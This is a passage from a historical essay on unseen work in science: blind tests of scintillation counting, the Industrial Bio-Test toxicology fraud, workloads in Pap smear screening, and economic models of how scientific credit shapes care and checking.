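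This only partly supported Chadwick's belief in training, because counts can be consistent and still wrong, as Bessel had found with the personal equation. The Vienna counters had plenty of practice, and their results had been consistent for years.

### A test at Columbia

In July 1929, a year and a half after Chadwick's visit to Vienna, Bergen Davis and his doctoral student A. H. Barnes at Columbia University published an experiment in which they sent alpha particles through a tube with a stream of electrons. The alpha particles seemed to capture electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. Davis and Barnes set the speed by adjusting a voltage, and a change of about a hundredth of a volt was enough to make the effect vanish. A magnet separated the particles that had captured electrons from the rest, and Barnes counted their flashes. By early 1930 he had counted more than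 700,000.

Theorists in Europe and America struggled to explain the result. In Cambridge, Chadwick asked two research students, H. C. Webster and Norman de Bruyne, to repeat the experiment with an electrical counter. They found nothing, but they could not tell whether the effect was missing or their equipment was at fault.

Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, visited Columbia on April 23, 1930, with a colleague, Clarence Hewlett. They watched Barnes do about fifty counts, most of them lasting a little under two minutes. Another student, Harvard Hull, set the voltage, usually after talking it over with Barnes. Langmuir noticed that Barnes normally knew the voltage before counting, so he started whispering different voltages to Hull.

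Barnes counted 96 flashes at 325.10 volts, well off the supposed peak, without knowing that the voltage had changed. He then went back to the peak, knowing he was there, and counted only 54. He and Hull decided the peak must have moved, searched for it again and placed it at 325.03 volts.

After lunch Langmuir planned a longer test in which Hull would sometimes switch the voltage off, but he realized just in time that Barnes would be able to tell. Barnes sat about four feet from Hull, with enough light to see him lean back in his chair whenever there was no voltage to adjust. Langmuir therefore told Hull to use 320 volts instead, where there should have been no capture, and to keep pretending to adjust the dial.

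| | At the supposed peak, 325.03 volts | Away from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes knew the voltage | 110, 97 (average 103.5) | 48, 57, 58 at zero volts (average 54.3) |
| Barnes did not know | 55, 94, 47, 58, 60, 61 (average 62.5) | 45, 75, 91 at 320 volts (average 70.3) |

The bottom row leaves out a count of 102 at 325.05 volts, a count of 10 that Barnes blamed on an out-of-focus microscope, and a count he gave up because he was tired. Barnes counted nearly twice as many flashes at the peak as away from it when he knew the voltage, but slightly fewer at the peak when he did not. Hewlett, who had also tried counting, knew the voltage but had no stake in the result. He counted 25 flashes both times with the voltage on, and 16 and 22 with it off.

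Langmuir explained all this to Davis in a 22-page letter. He cited Pettersson and Kirsch's book, with its elaborate rules for counting in Vienna, to show how other laboratories guarded against mistakes. He apparently did not know what Chadwick had found there.

Davis and Barnes repeated the experiment with electrical counters and published a retraction in May 1931. They wrote that they had known from the start that suggestion might affect the counts, but had thought their precautions were adequate. So an account of the Vienna visit might not have stopped them, though it would have given them a specific test to try.

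Langmuir was discreet as well. He sent a copy of his letter to the physicist Niels Bohr, asking that it be used only to save other people from wasted work. Bohr passed it to Chadwick. Webster's months of work produced a short note in *Nature*. He had to tell his funder that he would probably never publish a full account of his experiment, for reasons "of a somewhat confidential nature".

### Were the counters too hard to see?

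The three women in Vienna did all the counting, and Chadwick does not name them in his letters, so theirs looks like a clear case of invisible work. Pettersson may have gone wrong because he treated them as instruments, but these facts alone don't show that.

Their position at the institute was probably better than that suggests. Rentetzi (2004), in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Interwar Vienna*, found that more than a third of its personnel between 1919 and 1934 were women. They were experienced researchers or students, and they published at the same rate as the men. Marietta Blau, Elisabeth Kara-Michailova and Elisabeth Rona all worked in Pettersson's group. Pettersson reported in 1928 that each member had their own research theme and that colleagues spent months helping one another with preparations. Rutherford had no women among his students or collaborators in Cambridge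 in the 1920s, which may be one reason the arrangement struck Chadwick as odd.

Rentetzi also objects to the common assumption that women went into radioactivity because they were more willing than men to do tedious work. Pettersson's remark to Chadwick fits poorly with her picture of the institute, since he apparently believed this and gave the women the tedious work. But a person can do the dullest job in a laboratory and still publish under her own name. Higher standing would not have protected anyone from seeing what she expected to see, and a researcher who shared in the group's claims had, if anything, more reason to hope for flashes.

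Columbia is the better test because Barnes was credited, as second author of the first paper and sole author of the next. His doctorate also depended on the work. He was proud of his counting and told Langmuir he could do it for six hours a day. The Cambridge students got much less credit for their counts, but they usually did not know what the experiment was about, and they were right about carbon.

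The lack of blind counts explains the false results in Vienna and at Columbia much better than the low visibility of the people counting does. In Vienna, two counters saw protons on the Saturday. On the Monday, Chadwick changed the order of the settings and the expected difference between them disappeared, although nobody had given the counters more credit or better pay in the meantime. At Columbia, the difference disappeared when Barnes no longer knew the voltage.

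The Vienna mistake may have lasted so long partly because the counters' work was out of sight. Pettersson and Kirsch had published their counting rules in 1926, and Chadwick had discussed them with Pettersson in Cambridge, but what he saw in Vienna still surprised him. For four years the two sides had argued about microscopes, radium and polonium. The useful question was what the counter knew before she started to count, and Chadwick could test that only by being in the room with her.

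## Contract toxicology and Pap smear screening, 1970 to 1992

Chadwick found the problem in Vienna by going there and taking charge of the counting, but American regulators in the 1970s seldom saw the laboratory work they relied on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged drugs, soap ingredients and pesticides from reports that manufacturers submitted and had often paid outside laboratories to produce. Women who had a Pap smear, a test for early signs of cervical cancer, similarly depended on a laboratory they knew nothing about.

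### The rat rooms at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It did about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, or 35% to 40% of all the tests done by the country's private laboratories.

In a long-term study, the staff fed a chemical to groups of rats at several doses for about two years and gave none to a control group. They weighed the rats and recorded deaths, and a pathologist examined the tissues under a microscope. The comparison works only if the staff know how long each rat was on the chemical and find dead rats before their tissues decay.

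Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, worked on IBT's studies of PCBs, chemicals that Monsanto sold for use in electrical equipment, paint and carbonless copy paper. He testified years later that wild rats had got into the rooms and chewed the feet off caged rats. Some laboratory rats had escaped and bred with the wild ones, so the technicians couldn't tell them apart. Dead rats decomposed until they "would ooze through the bottom of their cages", leaving no tissue for a pathologist to study. The smell was so bad that a caretaker did not want to go in to change the water bottles. Caretakers also reported that someone had replaced dead animals with live ones without acknowledging it.

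Smith searched the department for the rats' body weights and found that for some periods nobody had recorded any. According to Smith, Paul Wright, who ran the rat laboratory, made up the missing numbers "out of his head" and gave them to Smith for the report. Otis Fancher, a more senior toxicologist, wrote to a colleague in 1972 that he was ashamed to publish the work. He thought much of the data was "either fudged or collected with carelessness of incompetence".

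Monsanto was IBT's largest customer. Wright had been a chemist at Monsanto before he joined IBT, and he returned to Monsanto in late 1972 as toxicology manager. In 1975 IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, sent Monsanto a draft report that described one PCB mixture as "slightly tumorigenic". George Levinskas, a Monsanto manager, asked him to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and Calandra did.

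### Where the staff's knowledge stopped

In 1981 a federal grand jury in Chicago charged Calandra, Wright and two other IBT managers, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank, with fraud. The indictment, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, covers four studies. In one, IBT tested TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in soap, on rats for Monsanto. IBT reported that 480 rats had been on the study for 24 months. According to the grand jury, there were many more rats, a large number had been on the study for much less time, and the table of deaths omitted many deaths. In a study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn, IBT reported blood and urine tests that nobody had done.

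The table traces information from the people who had it toward the regulators. The first two rows come from testimony and letters that came out in later lawsuits against Monsanto, and the other three are the grand jury's allegations.

| Who knew | What they knew | What IBT reported |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Smith and the caretakers | Rats had rotted in their cages, and body weights were missing | Body weights with the gaps filled in |
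| Otis Fancher, toxicologist | Much of the PCB data was fudged or careless | PCBs did not cause cancer |
| Donovan Gordon, IBT's pathologist | TCC had damaged the testes of rats even at the lowest dose | Gordon had found no difference between these rats and the controls |
| William Ribelin, a pathologist whom Monsanto hired | The same damage, which he described in a written report | Nothing about his examination |
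| IBT's own auditors, April 1976 | Two mouse studies for another company, Chemagro, had run for 14 months | The studies had run for 18 months |

The lowest dose is especially important to a regulator. If it does no harm, the FDA can use it to work out a safe level of exposure, but if it is harmful, the study has not established a safe level.

Low status explains only part of this. Like Smith and the caretakers, two pathologists had little influence over the reports, even though the whole study depended on their judgment. IBT even named Gordon in the TCC report and credited him with the opposite of what he had found. His name did not help readers discover this without his notes.

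The FDA became suspicious in 1976, when it noticed inconsistent data in one of the studies. It sent questions to IBT, and according to the grand jury, the managers answered with more false statements. In July 1977, A. J. Frisque, then IBT's president, admitted to Monsanto executives that he guessed the problems amounted to fraud. Monsanto promoted Wright that year, maintained after his indictment that he was innocent, and paid for his legal defense. EPA (1983) reported that on October 21, 1983, the court in Chicago found three former IBT officials, Wright, Keplinger and Plank, guilty of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

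Monsanto's interest in the results is a good explanation for the rewording of the PCB report and the missing damage at the lowest dose of TCC, but it doesn't explain why IBT also deceived its customers. IBT's managers hid the April 1976 audit from Chemagro for over a year, and Chemagro had nothing to gain from paying for a study that a regulator might throw out. IBT needed a finished report to satisfy a customer, and invented body weights hid the fact that nobody had weighed the rats, even if they didn't necessarily make the chemical look safe.

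Being out of sight made both kinds of fraud easier. The FDA read tables in which a made-up weight looked like a real one, and the people who could tell them apart worked for the managers who were making the numbers up. This is the second of the four routes from invisibility to bad results, in which people who see a fault cannot get anyone to listen. But naming Smith in the acknowledgments would not have given him a way to reach the FDA, and he had entered some of the false numbers himself.

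### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in 1979. The EPA set matching standards for pesticides and toxic chemicals in 1983. It had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them later needed lengthy retesting.

Under these rules, every study has a named study director, a scientist responsible for how the staff carry it out and for the interpretation and reporting of the results. Anyone who records data by hand must write promptly and in ink, and date and sign or initial each entry. A correction must leave the original legible and give a reason for the change. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work during the study and checks the final report against the raw data.

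These rules would have made several of IBT's false statements harder to produce. Missing body weights would have left a visible gap, and Wright or Smith would have had to sign for any number that filled it. The rules also require the final report to include a signed report from each scientist who took part, so the FDA should have received Gordon's finding in his own words. The rules let an inspector find out who weighed a particular rat and when, but they don't give the technician public credit.

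Critics of the rules object that they ensure careful records but not a sound study. If a chemical gives one rat in 100 a rare tumor, the chance that a group of 50 rats contains no such tumor is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, however careful the records are. A study can also comply with the rules while using doses that are too low or a strain of rat that is unusually resistant to the chemical.

One weakness of the quality assurance unit is that it reports to the laboratory's management. IBT's auditors discovered that the mouse studies were too short, but their managers kept the finding from the customer. A unit with legal duties is harder to ignore, but it is still paid by the laboratory, which is paid by the sponsor.

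### Reading a Pap smear

To take a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A laboratory stains the slide and passes it to a cytotechnologist, or screener, who searches it for abnormal cells under a microscope. The pathologist Koss (1989) estimated in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* that a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and a good screener has to look at all of them. The few abnormal ones may look only slightly unusual.

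The screener marks any suspicious cells in ink, and a pathologist then makes the diagnosis. If the screener finds nothing, usually nobody looks at the slide again. The pathologist therefore catches most false alarms but few of the cancers the screener misses.

Koss thought a careful reading of a slide took at least five minutes, which allows at most 12 slides an hour, or 90 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. He believed that few people could keep up that pace and that screeners needed a ten-minute break every hour. He considered 50 patients a day a reasonable limit, but admitted that no controlled study supported it.

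Koss knew of only one test of faster reading. Andrew Ricci, whom Koss called superbly talented, spent no more than two minutes on each slide and flagged 562 of 4,046 adequate cases for further study. Seventeen of these were precancerous. When other screeners reread the cases that Ricci had called normal, they found three significant cervical abnormalities and two cancers of the womb lining. Ricci had therefore missed three of the 20 cervical cases, or 15%. There was no slower reading by Ricci for comparison, so nobody could say how many of the misses were due to speed.

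Patients and doctors saw very little of this work. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, described a malpractice case against a laboratory that put a pathologist's signature on every Pap report, even when the pathologist had not looked at the slides. Koss complained that insurers treated the test like an automated procedure, although its result depended entirely on human judgment.

### Paid by the slide

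On November 2, 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* published the first of Walt Bogdanich's articles on laboratories it called "Pap mills", which read huge numbers of smears cheaply. Bogdanich blamed missed cancers on excessive workloads, poor quality control and badly educated staff, according to *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2009). He won a Pulitzer Prize for the series in 1988, and Congress held hearings that spring.

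In California, a laboratory could not require a screener to read more than 75 slides a day. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 article *Pap Smears* reported that many laboratories got around this limit by paying per slide, since the law let screeners volunteer to read more. Full-time screeners started at roughly $14,000 to $26,000 a year, and some took second jobs. Donald York, president of the state's cytotechnologists' association, estimated that about 150 screeners in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs and read an average of 150 to 250 slides a day each. At Koss's five minutes a slide, 250 slides would take almost 21 hours.

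York was frank about why they did it. When someone offers you money, he said, "it's hard to say no", and he thought screeners could convince themselves that they were still doing a good job. (Economists have a theory of what piece rates do to quality, which belongs with the later discussion of incentives.)

Laboratories paid so little partly because their prices were low. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported in 1990 that some sold Pap smears for as little as $1 to win a doctor's orders for more profitable tests. California let doctors mark up the price, so a doctor could earn more by choosing a cheaper laboratory.

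Central Pathology, in Tarzana, read nearly 700,000 smears in a year, more than half of those in Southern California. It required full-time screeners to read 100 slides a day and paid them $1 for every case above that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests*. In 1989 state inspectors reread 1,103 of its slides and alleged 234 errors, or 21%. The state closed the laboratory and ordered it to offer new tests to hundreds of thousands of women. The company objected that its inspection record had been perfect for 27 years. If so, either its work had become much worse or earlier inspectors had not looked closely at its slides.

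Robin Sealander, a 26-year-old from Baldwin Park, California, had three negative Pap smears, the last in late 1985 after months of bleeding. Four months later another doctor could see her cervical cancer with the naked eye, and she died 15 months after that. Her father sued the laboratory and her gynecologist, who settled. A pathologist testified that the last smear might have been too poor to read, and that the laboratory should have asked for another. If so, even a slow and careful screener might have found no cancer cells, but should have noticed that the sample was inadequate.

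### Counting missed abnormalities

Published error rates for Pap smears are easy to misread, because people divided by different totals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, defined a laboratory's false-negative rate as

false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

where FN is the number of abnormal slides that the laboratory called normal and TP is the number it caught. Suppose screeners read 1,000 slides and find 20 abnormal ones, and a second reading of the other 980 turns up five more. The false-negative rate is 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%, even though the laboratory was wrong about only five slides in 1,000.

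The state calculated Central Pathology's 21% by dividing the errors by all the slides it inspected, so it is not this kind of rate. Koss estimated that at most 10% of smears are abnormal, so if the slides were an ordinary batch, more than half of the errors must have been something other than missed abnormalities. The state's health director said the company had issued results for slides that were blank or had too few cells, which the company denied.

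Laboratories usually checked screeners by rereading a sample of the slides reported as normal. To get a federal license for work across state lines, a laboratory had to recheck 10% of these slides, or 98 of the 980 in the CDC's example. The sample would include none of the five abnormal slides about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the laboratory would often pass its own check while missing a fifth of abnormal smears. Koss called the 10% check a very poor measure.

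He also described a better-sounding check, in which a supervisor secretly slipped known abnormal slides into a screener's ordinary work. Experienced screeners learned to recognize the planted slides and read them with extra care, so the check fell short of a blind test.

Inspectors had the same trouble with whole laboratories. The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed state inspection staff for *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989). Almost 90% of them believed laboratories gave test samples special treatment, but only 27 states had evidence of it.

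### What the 1988 law changed

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988. The version in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) required the health department to set a maximum number of slides that one person could screen in 24 hours, but gave no figure. Every laboratory had to record how many slides each screener read each day and how many hours it took. The law also called for rules on rescreening, including a second look at a patient's earlier slides after an abnormal result, and for regular tests of individual screeners.

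The health department's rule of February 1992 set the maximum at 100 slides and required laboratories to allow at least eight hours for that many. The maximum applies to a screener's combined total across all laboratories. Supervisors must also set an individual limit for each screener and review it every six months, based partly on rechecked normal slides.

Screening a hundred slides in eight hours without breaks leaves 4.8 minutes for each, a slightly faster pace than Koss thought a careful reader could manage. The pathologist Ann Moriarty said regulators chose the numbers "without any scientific backing" (Paxton, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, 2010). California settled on a limit of 80 slides a day, and New York was still proposing 80 for cervical slides in the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026).

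For the yearly test, a screener reads ten slides in two hours and needs 90% to pass. The screener earns ten points for each correct answer and loses five for calling a cancer or a serious precancerous change normal. A screener who makes one such mistake and gets the other nine slides right scores 90 − 5 = 85 and fails. Anyone who fails three times has to stop reading patients' slides until they have had at least 35 hours of further training and passed a new test.

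Two consumer groups sued over the test's slow pace. It required screeners to read only five slides an hour, although the workload rule allowed 12.5 in their normal work and Congress had asked for testing under normal working conditions where practicable. Screeners and pathologists replied that a test is more stressful than a normal day's work and has more abnormal slides. The groups won in 1995, but an appeals court partly reversed the decision in 1996, and the health department later dropped its plan for a faster test. By 1997 only Maryland had an approved testing program.

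### Sixty-six cancers, or eleven

*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) used a computer simulation of how cervical cancer develops to estimate the law's possible effect. If the law cut the false-negative rate from 15% to 5%, and just as many women got tested, it would prevent 66 invasive cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

Better screening costs more, though, and some women would stop getting tested if the price went up. Under moderate assumptions about how many would stop, the simulation showed only 11 cancers prevented per 100,000. Higher prices would cancel five-sixths of the benefit. Other published guesses about price and accuracy gave results ranging from a large fall in cancer to a large rise, especially among uninsured women. The researchers wanted the government to delay the rules until somebody had measured the real false-negative rate.

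Repeated testing helps to explain why a threefold improvement in accuracy would prevent so few cancers. The CDC calculated that a laboratory that misses 25% of abnormal slides will miss the same woman three years in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). This assumes the misses are independent, as Geiger and Werner's formula did for flashes. But a lesion that sheds few cells is hard to find every year, and a woman may keep going back to the same careless laboratory. Loretta Embree, a Californian whose smears went to three laboratories over four years, was told each time that they were normal. A pathologist later told her that at least three had been abnormal.

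Nobody ran a controlled trial of the law. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) warned that it might reverse the fall in deaths from cervical cancer, but this doesn't seem to have happened. The American Cancer Society expected 7,000 American women to die of the disease in 1988 and 4,900 in 1997. The law may have had little to do with this decline, because deaths had already been falling for decades.

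Moriarty believes the workload limits were one of the main reasons screening improved, and that the yearly tests mostly made people better at taking tests. She compared the new limits with quotas of over 200 slides a day that some screeners had before 1988. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, was less impressed with how they applied the rules. He estimated that supervisors gave 95% to 99% of screeners the maximum of 100 slides, which suggests that the individual limits were often a formality. He had never known a laboratory to discover before he did that a screener had gone over the limit.

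### Piece rates and hidden work

Screeners were scarce before the law. In 1988 about a fifth of the screening jobs in California were vacant, and only nine students in the state were training to fill them. The law limited how many slides each person could read, so laboratories needed more people to read the same number of smears. By 1990 salaries in the Los Angeles area had risen in two years from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000, and the price of a Pap smear had risen too.

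These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of piece rates. Within a few years, screeners read fewer slides, earned more per slide and faced regular tests, and laboratories knew that inspectors and reporters were watching. Koss had found almost no research on speed and accuracy in 1989. Moriarty could cite newer studies in which screeners missed more as their workload went up, which supports the case against piece rates. Low pay probably made the problem worse, because it gave screeners a reason to take extra slides or a second job.

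A sponsor's interest in a particular result explains much less in Pap smear screening than at IBT. No doctor or patient wanted a false negative, and a laboratory gained nothing from one except the time it had saved.

The screeners' invisibility seems to have mattered mainly because it affected price. A doctor who received a normal result could not tell whether the screener had spent two minutes on the slide or eight, so laboratories could compete on price without losing customers over quality. Dorothy Rosenthal, the chief of cytology at UCLA Medical Center, said in 1990 that doctors were for the first time willing to pay more for accuracy, and that in the past "the cheapest was the best". Doctors had learned from the publicity that cheap smears were often bad, but not who had read any particular slide.

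Under the law, a woman with a normal result still did not know who had read her slide, but an inspector could now look up how many others that person had read on the same day.

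## How scientific credit directs effort, from 1957 on

A screener who earned a dollar for every extra slide had an obvious reason to hurry, but scientists usually earn a salary whatever they publish. In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed that scientists work mainly for recognition from other scientists. He was trying to explain why so many of them, including Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, had fought over who discovered something first. Science values originality, Merton argued, and scientists learn that they have been original when their peers give them credit for it. He warned that people who badly want to be first may steal ideas or invent data, although he thought fraud was rare.

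Recognition also helps scientists get better facilities for their next project. Checking someone else's data or maintaining software usually brings much less recognition. If Merton was right, ambitious people will neglect or avoid such work.

### Credit goes to the famous

Merton returned to the subject in 1968 with *The Matthew Effect in Science*, which drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists got too much credit for joint work and unknown ones too little. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty.

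Some laureates tried to counteract this effect by putting their own names last. One said that people would credit him wherever his name appeared, but would think his coauthors were "just technicians" if it came first. Others left their names off, but then the paper might go unread. About half of the research reports in core psychology journals reached 1% or less of psychologists within a couple of months. A famous name helps readers decide what to read, so Merton thought the effect could hurt junior scientists and still help good work spread.

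He gave more examples twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988). The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby had published two papers back to back in a journal. Hubby was first author of the one that described a new method, and Lewontin of the one that applied it. By 1985 other researchers had cited the method paper about 310 times and the application about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby blamed the difference on the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was better known to the population geneticists who read the papers. But the papers also differed in content, and readers may have cared more about the findings than about the method.

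Another of Merton's examples is more about reliability. S. K. Roy, a student of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in India, ran important experiments on improving rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit. But Roy had no doctorate, so Haldane expected other people to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it." Readers who reason like this may ignore a sound result because of who produced it.

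Merton misallocated some credit himself by publishing the 1968 paper alone. In 1973 he conceded that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been a coauthor. The omission was unfair to Zuckerman, but it doesn't weaken the paper's argument. Like most of Merton's evidence, the omission shows who got credit, but not whether the work would have been better if the credit had gone to someone else.

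### Rushing into print

The philosopher Remco Heesen asked what the pursuit of credit does to the results themselves. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, considers a scientist who must decide how sure to be before she publishes. Let *p* be the probability that her result will hold up, and λ(*p*) the number of studies she can expect to finish in a year at that standard. The surer she wants to be, the fewer studies she finishes. Reviewers accept a correct result with probability β, but they also accept a wrong one with probability α. Her expected credit per year is

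*C*(*p*) = [*a* × β × *p* + *e* × α × (1 − *p*)] × λ(*p*)

where *a* is the credit for publishing a correct result and *e* the credit for publishing a wrong one. The formula for the social value of her work is the same, with the value of each kind of result in place of the credit. Heesen assumes that society values correct results as highly as scientists do, but that a wrong result is worth less to society than the credit its author gets for it. Scientists often go on citing a result after others have failed to reproduce it, and even after a journal has retracted it. Meanwhile the mistake may mislead other researchers or harm patients.

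Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that reviewers accept every correct result and 40% of wrong ones. A published result that is correct earns one unit of credit and does one unit of good, while a wrong one earns half a unit of credit and does half a unit of harm. For the speed, take λ(*p*) = 1 − *p*², the curve that Heesen uses as an illustration. Then

credit = (0.2 + 0.8*p*)(1 − *p*²), which is highest at *p* = 0.50

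social value = (1.2*p* − 0.2)(1 − *p*²), which is highest at *p* ≈ 0.64

The scientist gets the most credit by publishing when she is 50% sure, but society would prefer her to wait until she is 64% sure. At the lower standard she finishes about a quarter more studies. Heesen proves that under his assumptions a credit-seeking scientist never sets a higher standard than is best for society, and except in special cases she sets a lower one. This result doesn't depend on dishonesty or competition, though competition would presumably make her hurry more.

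Even a scientist who cared only about society would publish some mistakes, because perfect certainty would take forever. Her interests conflict with society's only because reviewers accept some wrong results. If they accepted none, both formulas in the example would peak at about 58%. Reviewers usually work unpaid and anonymously, so in this model the quality of a credited person's work depends on people who get almost no credit.

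Heesen doubts there is an easy remedy. Stricter reviewers would also reject more good papers. Judging papers after publication wouldn't help much, since readers would still have to decide quickly what to read and cite. A limit on the number of papers per scientist would have to be set precisely, and the right number may differ between scientists. Hiring committees could pay more attention to which of a candidate's results others have refuted, though this too would only narrow the gap. Heesen doesn't go as far as recommending any of these steps.

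Real scientists also care about things other than credit. Heesen replies that those who publish quickly are more likely to succeed, so hurried work should spread even if nobody intends it. Paul Smaldino, who had studied the same process with the anthropologist Richard McElreath, wrote on Social Science Space that most scientists are honest, but that incentives can change a field's norms without anyone meaning to change them.

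The results of attempts to repeat published work are consistent with this account. Researchers reproduced fewer than 40% of prominent results in psychology and about 60% in a study of social science experiments. Heesen admits that low replication rates alone don't prove that anyone rushed, because a field may have few true discoveries to make.

### Publishing and checking

Heesen's scientist has one task and chooses how well to do it, but many workers have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of schools that pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover.

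Suppose a researcher spends *t*₁ hours a day on publishing and *t*₂ hours on checking. She earns *w*₁ for each hour of publishing and *w*₂ for each hour of checking, in money or in credit that is worth as much to her. Her payoff is

*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ − *c*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The cost *c* depends only on her total working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so she works some hours even on a fixed salary. Say she is happy to work six hours, and working *T* hours costs her $5 × (*T* − 6)².

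With no bonus for either task, she works six hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. If her employer asks for three hours of publishing and three of checking, she has no reason to refuse.

Now the employer adds a bonus of $20 an hour for publishing and nothing for checking. She will work eight hours, the point at which the burden of one more hour equals the pay for it. Spending them all on publishing gives her a payoff of 8 × $20 − $20 = $140. One hour of checking would reduce it to 7 × $20 − $20 = $120, so she does none. The bonus makes her work two hours longer, but she is no longer willing to check. If unchecked results are worthless, the employer was better off paying a fixed salary.

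Many people would still do some checking, out of conscience or because they enjoy it. Suppose checking is worth $40 an hour to her at first, and this falls by $10 with every hour she does. She then checks until another hour of checking is worth no more to her than an hour's pay for publishing. Suppose also that the value of her day's work to the employer is $10 × *t*₁ × *t*₂, so the work is worth nothing if she skips either task.

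| Bonus per hour of publishing | Hours publishing | Hours checking | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 4 | $80 |
| $10 | 4 | 3 | $120 |
| $20 | 6 | 2 | $120 |
| $30 | 8 | 1 | $80 |
| $40 | 10 | 0 | $0 |

A small bonus helps and a large one does harm. The best bonus for the researcher and her employer together is $10, because at $20 she works an hour longer for the same result. It follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, which for this case, leaving out errors of measurement, is

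*w*₁ = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is what one more hour of publishing is worth to the employer, *B*₂ is what one more hour of checking is worth, and *s* is the amount of checking that an extra hour of publishing displaces. At four hours of publishing and three of checking, another hour of publishing is worth $30 but displaces half an hour of checking worth $20, so the bonus should be $10. An employer who considered only publishing would offer $30 and get less valuable work overall.

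Rewarding a task weakly can be best even when the task is valuable and easy to measure, because some other task is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many people work for fixed salaries, and why contracts for home repairs seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. They also point to studies of electronics companies, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This evidence supports the theory's predictions about contracts, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a particular scheme causes.

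The model also suggests that uncredited workers aren't necessarily careless. A tester who earns a fixed salary and is unknown outside the company may have less reason to skimp on checking than a researcher building a reputation. Public credit for checking would help only if readers could tell good checking from bad. If readers credited testers for the number of tests they published, testers could also start to skimp on checking each one.

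Reputation is harder to adjust than a bonus, though. An employer can cut the $20 bonus to $10, but a laboratory director can't make other scientists admire papers less.

Another solution is to divide the tasks between different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if an employer has two equally able workers, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should do the rest, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) proposes something similar for science. It argues that in the fields with the worst problems, nobody is explicitly responsible for repeating other people's experiments or rewarded for doing so, and that this work needs a separate reward system. Some jobs can't be divided this way. Speed and care are both part of reading a Pap smear, so an employer can't assign them to different people.

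### When competition for credit helps

Some philosophers think the pursuit of credit often benefits science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule, and who all agree that one is more promising. If each chemist picks that method, nobody is left to try the other in case the first fails.

Kitcher compares them with chemists who only want to win a prize. Suppose there are 90 of them, and that with enough people the better method has a 50% chance of success and the worse one 40%. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed, and that everyone who used it is then equally likely to win. A crowded method is a poor bet for someone who wants the prize, so some chemists switch. They stop switching when the chances are equal:

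0.50 / 50 = 0.40 / 40 = 0.01

Fifty chemists use the better method and 40 use the worse one, and each has about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Together they have a nearly 90% chance of finding the structure, compared with 50% for the high-minded chemists.

The first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, and those close behind get none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) similarly argues that science rewards researchers this way because doing so spreads them among research programs to society's benefit.

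Kitcher knew that credit could fail to spread researchers across methods. If one person working alone on the unpopular method has almost no chance of success, nobody wants to be the first to switch. He suggested that a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once may solve this. Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, and the models behaved quite differently. The two conclude that the models are too fragile to show that the priority rule divides labor in the best way.

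Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognize whether an answer is correct, so his chemists need nobody to check it. This assumption matters more for the people in this history. Heesen's model gives an equally good result when reviewers never accept a mistake, so the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Competition for credit can work well where errors are easy to see, as in a proof that a computer can check, but it is riskier where finding a mistake takes skilled work that earns no credit.

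Credit can also bias the person who gets it, as it may have biased Barnes when he counted flashes at Columbia.

### Data work at AI projects

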